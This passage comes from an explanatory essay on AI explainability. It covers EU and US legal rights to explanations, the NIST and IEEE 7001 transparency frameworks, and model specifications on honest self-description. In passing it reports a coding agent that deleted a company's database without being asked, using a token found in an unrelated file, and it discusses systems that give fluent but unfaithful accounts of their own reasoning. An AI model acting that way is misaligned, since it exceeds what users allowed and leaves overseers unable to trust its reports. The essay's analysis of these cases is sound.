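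An Austrian court later applied the judgment to a credit agency that denied making automated decisions. PPC Land's *Austrian court mandates greater transparency in automated credit decisions* reports that the court rejected this defence because other companies relied substantially on the agency's scores. Otherwise, an agency could avoid having to explain its scores by describing them as mere advice.

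The authority also acted on a complaint from noyb, a privacy group, about an energy supplier that had rejected a customer within minutes based on a credit agency's score. According to PPC Land's *Austrian authority rules credit scoring fully automated decisions unlawful*, the authority restricted both companies' data processing and ordered them to make extensive disclosures.

Austria's Supreme Administrative Court has since limited what companies must disclose. In November 2025 a lower court had found that a credit agency broke the law by withholding the statistical criteria behind a man's score. PPC Land's *Statistical credit score inputs fall outside GDPR, Austrian court rules* reports that the higher court overturned this finding on 11 June 2026, because general statistical inputs are not in themselves personal data. In Anna's case, the 6 per cent figure describes a postcode, not her,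 so she might be unable to demand it under the right to her own data. But her address is personal data, so the company should presumably still have to explain that it counted against her.

The data protection commissioner in Hamburg fined a financial company 492,000 euros over automated refusals of credit card applications, according to datenschutz notizen's *Automated credit scoring under scrutiny in Europe*. The commissioner reported the fine on 30 September 2025, according to Clyde & Co's *Lessons from Hamburg Commissioner for Data Protection and Freedom of Information’s €492,000* (2025). The company had neglected the same duty as D&B by failing to give applicants meaningful information.

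### Article 86 of the AI Act

The GDPR right covers decisions "based solely on automated processing". If a bank employee reads a score, considers the rest of the file and then refuses a loan, the applicant may not have this right. The EU's AI Act has a broader provision for such cases.

*Article 86*, as published by the European Commission, applies when an organisation bases a decision on output from a "high-risk" AI system in all but one of the fields listed in an annex to the Act. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person affected must consider that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. They can then obtain "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The organisation that used the system, not the company that built it, must provide the explanation.

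Article 86 applies only where EU law does not already provide a right to an explanation. CK would therefore still have to rely on the GDPR, while the bank's applicant might need Article 86.

It is uncertain whether the applicant can use Article 86 yet. Most of the AI Act became applicable on 2 August 2026. A few days earlier, an EU amendment had postponed three sections on high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for the fields in the annex. *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a summary by the law firm COBALT, lists creditworthiness assessment among the postponed uses. Article 86 is in a different chapter, and the amendment did not postpone it, so on a literal reading it has applied since August.

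But as the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* points out, the postponed sections include the rules that classify systems as high-risk. A bank could argue that until those rules apply, no credit system is legally high-risk and nobody can invoke Article 86. That argument seems fairly strong, because the right depends on the classification. An applicant could reply that lawmakers who wanted to delay the right could have included it in the amendment. Until a court decides, the GDPR is the safer basis for a request wherever it applies.

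In its position paper *Consumers’ right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), the European Consumer Organisation (BEUC) wants courts and companies to read Article 86 of the AI Act in the light of CK's case. The AI Act and the GDPR both use the word "meaningful", and under both the explanation is supposed to help people exercise other rights. BEUC also asks for official guidelines under which companies would explain significant decisions without being asked, and would have to give reasons quickly if they thought they owed no explanation.

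It goes further and argues that an explanation should let consumers recognise breaches of the Act, such as biased data or a lack of human oversight. The text gives less support for this claim. A bank can describe the main elements of a decision without mentioning how it tested its training data, and a customer who needs that information may have to ask a regulator to obtain it.

### Specific reasons under American credit law

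In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, require lenders to give specific reasons when they refuse credit or take certain other steps against an applicant. Lenders give these reasons in adverse action notices. The duty is older than the current debate about AI and applies whether a person or a program made the decision.

| | GDPR, after CK's case | Article 86 of the AI Act | US credit law |
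|---|---|---|---|
| Who must explain | The company responsible for the automated decision, which can be a scoring company | The organisation that used the AI system | The lender |
| Which decisions | Solely automated decisions with significant effects | Significant decisions based on a listed high-risk system | Refusals of credit and other adverse actions |
| What the person receives | The procedure and principles actually applied to their data | The system's role and the main elements of the decision | The specific reasons |

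An American notice can be much shorter than Anna's letter. "Too many recent changes of address" might be enough, without explaining how the lender used her age or what the result would have been if she had moved only once. Anna would know what to dispute, but she would learn less about how the system works.

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a federal regulator, said in a circular that lenders had to give specific reasons for refusing someone, even when their algorithm was too complex for them to identify those reasons accurately (CFPB, 2022). In effect, a lender that could not explain a model's refusals could not lawfully use it to refuse people.

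A second circular, from the CFPB (2023), dealt with the sample forms that lenders use for these notices, which contain a checklist of common reasons. The bureau said that a lender using AI could not tick a reason that did not accurately describe the decision. If a form offered only "length of residence", for example, a lender that had rejected Anna for the number of her moves would have to write in the real reason. The bureau was requiring faithfulness, since Anna would have found "length of residence" plausible even though it was not why she was rejected.

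Neither circular is in force. The CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* lists both as withdrawn on 12 May 2025, when the bureau withdrew many guidance documents from across its history (CFPB, 2025). The withdrawal did not change the Act or Regulation B, so lenders must still give applicants specific reasons. But an applicant whose lender blames an inscrutable model can no longer cite the bureau's published guidance, and would have to persuade a court to read the law the same way.

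## NIST and IEEE: explain the conduct or state the limit

Legal rights to an explanation cover only certain decisions, and would not help a nurse whose robot is stuck in a doorway. For systems outside those laws, designers can use voluntary guidance. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government agency, published four principles of explainable AI in 2021. That year, IEEE, an international professional body for engineers, issued a standard that defines levels of transparency a system can meet or fail to meet.

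### Four principles

The NIST principles are for systems that someone intends or requires to be explainable. Phillips, Hahn and colleagues (2021), in *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, define them roughly as follows:

- Explanation: the system supplies evidence or reasons for its outputs or its process.
- Meaningful: the intended audience can understand the explanation.
- Explanation accuracy: the explanation correctly reflects how the system produced the output.
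- Knowledge limits: the system operates only in the conditions its designers planned for, and only when it is confident enough.

NIST deliberately made its "explanation" principle easy to satisfy. The hospital robot's polite answer, "I stopped to let you through", would satisfy it and would also be meaningful. The answer fails only on accuracy, which other researchers call faithfulness.

An explanation can be meaningful but not very accurate, or the reverse. Phillips and colleagues use the example of a weather alert, "Tornado Warning: Take Action!" Everyone understands it, but it doesn't explain why forecasters issued it. They think the alert should be brief because people have to act fast. An engineer debugging a system needs the internal steps, which would mean nothing to most users. NIST lets the balance between the two principles depend on the situation.

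That is reasonable when an explanation leaves out details, but not when it includes false statements. The tornado alert omits the evidence but contains nothing untrue, whereas "I stopped to let you through" misstates rule 17 rather than shortening it. A designer could tell omissions from false statements by checking whether each part of the short explanation matches something in the full one.

### Declining to answer and declining to explain

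Phillips and colleagues illustrate knowledge limits with a program that identifies birds. Given a picture of an apple, it should reply that it can't find a bird. If the picture shows a bird but is too blurry, it should report that it detected a bird but can't identify the species.

Admitting that one cannot explain an answer is different. Claude 3.5 Haiku was right that 36 plus 59 is 95, so it had no reason to withhold the answer. What it lacked was an accurate account of how it had done the sum. The bird program could be in any of four positions:

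| | It can explain | It cannot explain |
|---|---|---|
| It gives an answer | "This is a cardinal, mainly because of the red crest" | "This is a cardinal, but I can't tell which features decided it" |
| It declines to answer | "The picture is too blurry to identify the bird" | "I can't identify this bird, and I don't know why" |

NIST's knowledge limits principle covers the bottom row, but none of its principles covers the top right-hand cell, where the system has a good answer but no explanation for it. Read literally, the principles even count against such a system, because it gives no reasons. This could tempt a developer to add a weak explanation, since anyone can see whether an explanation is present, but researchers are still working out how to measure its accuracy.

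Phillips and colleagues reviewed how well humans meet NIST's four principles and found that they mostly don't. In studies of "choice blindness", participants gave reasons for choices they had never made. People also misreport which facial features they use to recognise someone, and experts can find it hard to put their skill into words. Yet people often know when they have made a mistake, even without feedback, and their confidence in a decision predicts its accuracy better than chance. Knowing whether an answer is right seems to be a separate ability from knowing how one reached it, and an AI system could well recognise when its answers are wrong without being able to explain how it produced them.

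### The nurse's ladder and the investigator's ladder

IEEE 7001, *Transparency of Autonomous Systems* (2021), applies to robots and to software such as medical or credit systems. It has a separate transparency scale from 0 to 5 for each of five groups: users, the general public, safety certifiers, accident investigators, and lawyers and expert witnesses. *IEEE P7001* (Winfield, Booth and colleagues, 2021) describes the draft standard and gives simplified versions of two of the scales for robots.

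Suppose the hospital robot brakes in the doorway because of glare on the floor, and the nurse's trolley runs into it. She breaks her wrist. The scale for users would give her these kinds of help:

| Level | What the robot's makers provide | What the nurse could learn |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A manual on how the robot behaves | It stops for anything within half a metre |
| 2 | An interactive simulation or visual guide | How suddenly it stops, and how far behind it to walk |
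| 3 | An answer to "why did you just do that?" | Its front sensor detected something close ahead |
| 4 | An answer to "what would you do if...?" | It would brake just as hard with a trolley behind it |
| 5 | A continuous explanation that adapts to the user | A spoken warning as it brakes, because she is close behind |

Winfield and colleagues describe a draft that left level 5 for users undefined, though it was defined later. Level 5 is the only level that might have stopped the accident as it was happening, although a nurse who had used the simulation might have kept her distance.

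The investigator gets recorded data instead of a conversation:

| Level | What the robot's makers provide | What the investigator could learn |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A recording of the robot's surroundings | The doorway was empty and the sun was on the floor |
| 2 | A timed log of sensor readings, commands and movements | The sensor reported an object at 0.4 metres, and the motors stopped |
| 3 | The same in a standard format, plus high-level decisions | The robot decided to stop, not to slow down |
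| 4 | The reasons for those decisions | Rule 17 applied |
| 5 | Tools for visualising the log | The false reading began as the robot entered the patch of sunlight |

Unlike the levels for users, these levels are cumulative. The robot's original log included rule 17, which is the kind of reason level 4 requires. Without a recording of the surroundings, however, the robot would not reach even level 1. This seems strict given how good the log is, but in this case the glare shows up in the recording.

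Neither scale would explain why the limit is half a metre. That reason belongs to the design rationale. The investigator might find it in the test results that the makers gave to safety certifiers, or in an ethical risk assessment, which is part of the scale for lawyers.

### Is the answer true?

Under IEEE 7001, an assessor decides whether a system has reached a level by checking that it has the required feature. The scale for users includes no test of honesty, so a robot with a "why did you just do that?" button that always replied "I stopped to let you through" might appear to reach level 3. It would not comply, because the standard defines transparency as a transfer of honest information relevant to the causes of an action.

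Winikoff, Thangarajah and Rodriguez (2025) try to fill this gap with *A Scoresheet for Explainable AI*. Assessors use the scoresheet to record how reliable a system's explanations are and what its developers do to ensure this. Winikoff and colleagues have most confidence in explanations generated from the module that made the decision, or from a log of what it did. If a separate model produces the explanations, developers can change the stated reason and check that the behaviour changes too. The scoresheet also covers contrastive questions, which IEEE 7001 does not.

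The IEEE 7001 working group disagreed about whether to require explanations. Some members questioned whether a system should do more than supply a log, because any explanation is the system's own interpretation and could introduce errors. They also worried that explanations might make people over-confident.

Winfield and colleagues work through two examples, a talking teddy bear with a chatbot inside and a robot vacuum cleaner for hospitals. Neither can answer "why did you just do that?" Winfield and colleagues consider this unnecessary for the vacuum cleaner because the robot has few behaviours and signals them with lights and sounds. The hospital's delivery robot could be excused on the same grounds. This seems too lenient, since a machine with only a few behaviours can still stop for a puzzling reason, and a robot with numbered rules could answer with little effort.

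### Who uses the standards

A system complies with IEEE 7001 if it reaches level 1 for a single group, so a robot with a decent manual would qualify. Winfield and colleagues warn that "compliant" alone is therefore misleading, and say makers should report a level for each group.

*Mind The Gap* (Schor, Norval and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 40 designers, developers and managers about the levels for users. Only 10 said they were likely to provide an explanation of the system's latest activity, as level 3 requires, and 14 said they were likely to provide what level 4 requires. The researchers then interviewed 22 of them about levels 1 to 3, using examples about credit scoring and video moderation. Four considered the level they were shown appropriate, about half did so only under certain conditions, and the rest did not. Several wanted more detail. One asked which "granularity" an explanation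 should have, which is the same problem of balancing meaning and accuracy that NIST describes.

Eighteen of the 22 did not use any standards when designing what users see. The study was done in late 2021, around the time IEEE 7001 came out, so it can't show how many companies have adopted that standard since. It does suggest that publishing a standard is not enough to get companies to use it.

Guidance that mentions IEEE 7001 is easier to find than products with published scores under it. For example, the law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Principle 2 Appropriate Transparency and Explainability* lists it among the technical standards to consider under the UK's AI principles. IEEE has not revised the standard. Catalogues listed it as active in summer 2026, and the sales page for IEEE (2021) showed no amendments or corrections.

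NIST published its principles as a report, and nobody certifies systems against them. Phillips and colleagues expected others to refine the principles, and NIST describes plans for measurement methods and a guide. International standards bodies have published newer documents. An ISO/IEC technical specification (2025) covers goals and methods for explainability from a system's first design to its retirement. ISO/IEC's *Transparency taxonomy of AI systems* (2025) is also a European standard.

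### What an agent would have to remember

IEEE 7001 specifies which questions a robot should answer, but not how. Langley, Meadows and colleagues (2017), in *Explainable Agency for Intelligent Autonomous Systems*, work backwards from the answers to what the system needs inside it. They imagine a military robot that carries out a mission with little supervision and then attends a debriefing. It should be able to:

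- explain the decisions it made while planning, including the alternatives, its reasons for rejecting them and what it expected from each
- report what it did, in more or less detail, and relate this to its goals and plans
- explain where events departed from the plan and how it adapted
- put all this in terms people know, such as beliefs, goals and activities.

To explain its conduct, an agent needs a way to represent choices and the criteria for making them, a memory of each episode that includes the options it turned down, and a way to search that memory to answer questions. Langley and colleagues knew of no system with all four abilities.

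The coding agent that deleted PocketOS's database does well on some items on this list. It could report its commands from the transcript and use familiar terms. But the published record doesn't show any options it rejected. Langley and colleagues compare the memory they want to the notes psychologists take when people solve problems aloud. A chain of thought is much like those notes, and keeping it would help, although models often leave out what influenced them.

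### One account from many parts

An agent's memory may also be spread over several components. In his 2024 paper *Towards Engineering Explainable Autonomous Systems*, Winikoff points out that most research explains one component at a time, while a real machine has many. In his example, a self-driving car hits a pedestrian, and an investigator asks why it didn't stop.

Three components share the decision. The sensing component detects an obstacle but doesn't brake, because another car is close behind. It passes the problem to a set of rules for common situations, which rejects a lane change. A planner then selects slowing down and hitting the obstacle as the least harmful option. The obstacle is a pedestrian carrying packages. The planner gives pedestrians priority, but the image software had not recognised the person as a human being.

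If the investigator queried only the planner, its explanation would be faithful but would miss the fault. Winikoff therefore proposes giving each component its own recorder and explainer, with a single interface for the user. Explainers with nothing to contribute could reply "don't ask me". Answers would come in parts that the user can query separately, with links to other components. The investigator could select "I could not perform an alternative manoeuvre" and follow the links back to the image software.

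The same design might have helped at Replit, where an interface could have sent the question about a rollback to the rollback system instead of the language model.

Winikoff presents this as a research programme and has not built the system. He leaves open what happens when no single component is responsible, and how the interface should respond if it gets no meaningful answer or more than one. The recorders also have to be tamper-proof, perhaps through separate hardware or encryption, so that a company can't edit the account after an accident.

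### What Anthropic and OpenAI ask of their models

Companies that make language models have also written down how their models should describe themselves. *Claude’s Constitution* (January 2026) sets out the values and behaviour Anthropic wants from Claude, and the company uses it in training. It says that Claude should basically never deceive anyone, even with a white lie, and should be open about its confidence and reasoning. The reasoning Claude writes before an answer can be exploratory, but it should reflect what drives its behaviour. Anthropic also wants Claude to be honest about what it did and didn't do, as a good professional would be.

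OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec. The *Model Spec* (2025) already asked models to be honest about their own reasoning, for instance about why they had refused a request. On 29 October 2026, OpenAI reorganised the document around five values, one of which is honesty and transparency. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes this value as being truthful about what the model knows, does and is uncertain about. Mowshowitz (2026) compared the two versions in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* and considers them similar in philosophy and practice.

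A model can follow such rules and still give a false account of itself. Someone who sincerely misremembers isn't lying, and it would be odd to say that Claude 3.5 Haiku lied when it said it had carried the one. The parts about confidence and uncertainty therefore matter most here. To follow them, a model has to treat its own reasons as uncertain even when it can produce a fluent explanation. It is still unclear how well training can teach this.

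Good examples might help, but Mowshowitz's main criticism of the new Model Spec is that many of its new examples have obvious answers and don't show what to do in difficult cases. A difficult case for self-explanation would be a transcript that contains a destructive command but no reason for it.

### An honest "I cannot explain this"

To be useful, an admission like this has to come at the right time. A system could apply a test along these lines:

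1. Find the action in the record. If it isn't there, tell the user so.
2. Look for a reason recorded at the time, such as a rule, a plan or written reasoning.
3. If there is none, check whether an experiment could supply one, for example by running the case again without the suspected cause.
4. If that isn't possible either, state that no explanation is available.

If every explainer in Winikoff's design returns "don't ask me", the interface could tell the user that it cannot explain the system's conduct. A language model that has learned to predict the results of experiments on itself has no record to search, so its developers could have it answer only the kinds of question it has answered well in tests.

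The admission should also include whatever the system does know. NIST's blurry bird is a good model, because the reply confirms that there is a bird, explains why the program can't name it and makes the next step obvious, which is to take a better picture. After the deletion at PocketOS, the agent might have written:

> I deleted a storage volume with one command, using a token I found in an unrelated file. You hadn't asked me to delete anything. I have no record of why I did it, and any reason I gave now would be a guess. I don't know whether the data is recoverable, so I suggest contacting Railway before restoring an older copy. The full list of commands is in the session transcript.

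This would be more useful to Crane than the confession he received, because he could check the statements about the command and the token and would know whom to call.

Companies could use such messages to avoid giving explanations. They have a motive, since explanations can reveal how a product works, and Phillips and colleagues warn that someone may be able to work out a trade secret by combining several harmless ones. So the system should distinguish "I have no record" from "I'm not allowed to show you". It should also log every admission, so that an auditor can compare a sample with the record. If the auditor finds the reason in the record in, say, 30 out of 100 cases, either the search is poor or somebody is using the message as an excuse. For a decision such as refusing a loan, even a true admission may not be good enough, and the company should perhaps use a system it can explain.

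Users might also leave a system that admits it cannot explain its behaviour for one that always has an answer. Phillips and colleagues assume that failing to give a rationale can affect trust, but they cite no experiment on such admissions. Microsoft's *Make clear why the system did what it did*, a guideline for designers, warns that the mere presence of an explanation increases trust, which may lead to over-reliance. If so, a system that admits it has no explanation will probably lose some trust, part of which was unfounded.

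The loan experiment by He and colleagues gives a rough idea of the trade-off. People who got no explanations were better at keeping a correct answer when the model was wrong, but less willing to follow the model when it was right. However, nobody in that group had asked for a reason and been told that the system could not give one. That might feel worse than never being offered a reason. One man in the Gothenburg conversations about music was told this and found it helpful, but he is one person, and nothing was at stake.

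A better test would give people the same advice, some of it wrong, with an invented reason, a bare admission of ignorance, or an admission with the known facts and a next step. Researchers would need to measure both when people followed the advice and how much they liked the system. If people do prefer the invented reason, a company that trains its model to admit ignorance will be at a disadvantage, which would be a good argument for putting the admission into a standard that also applies to its competitors.
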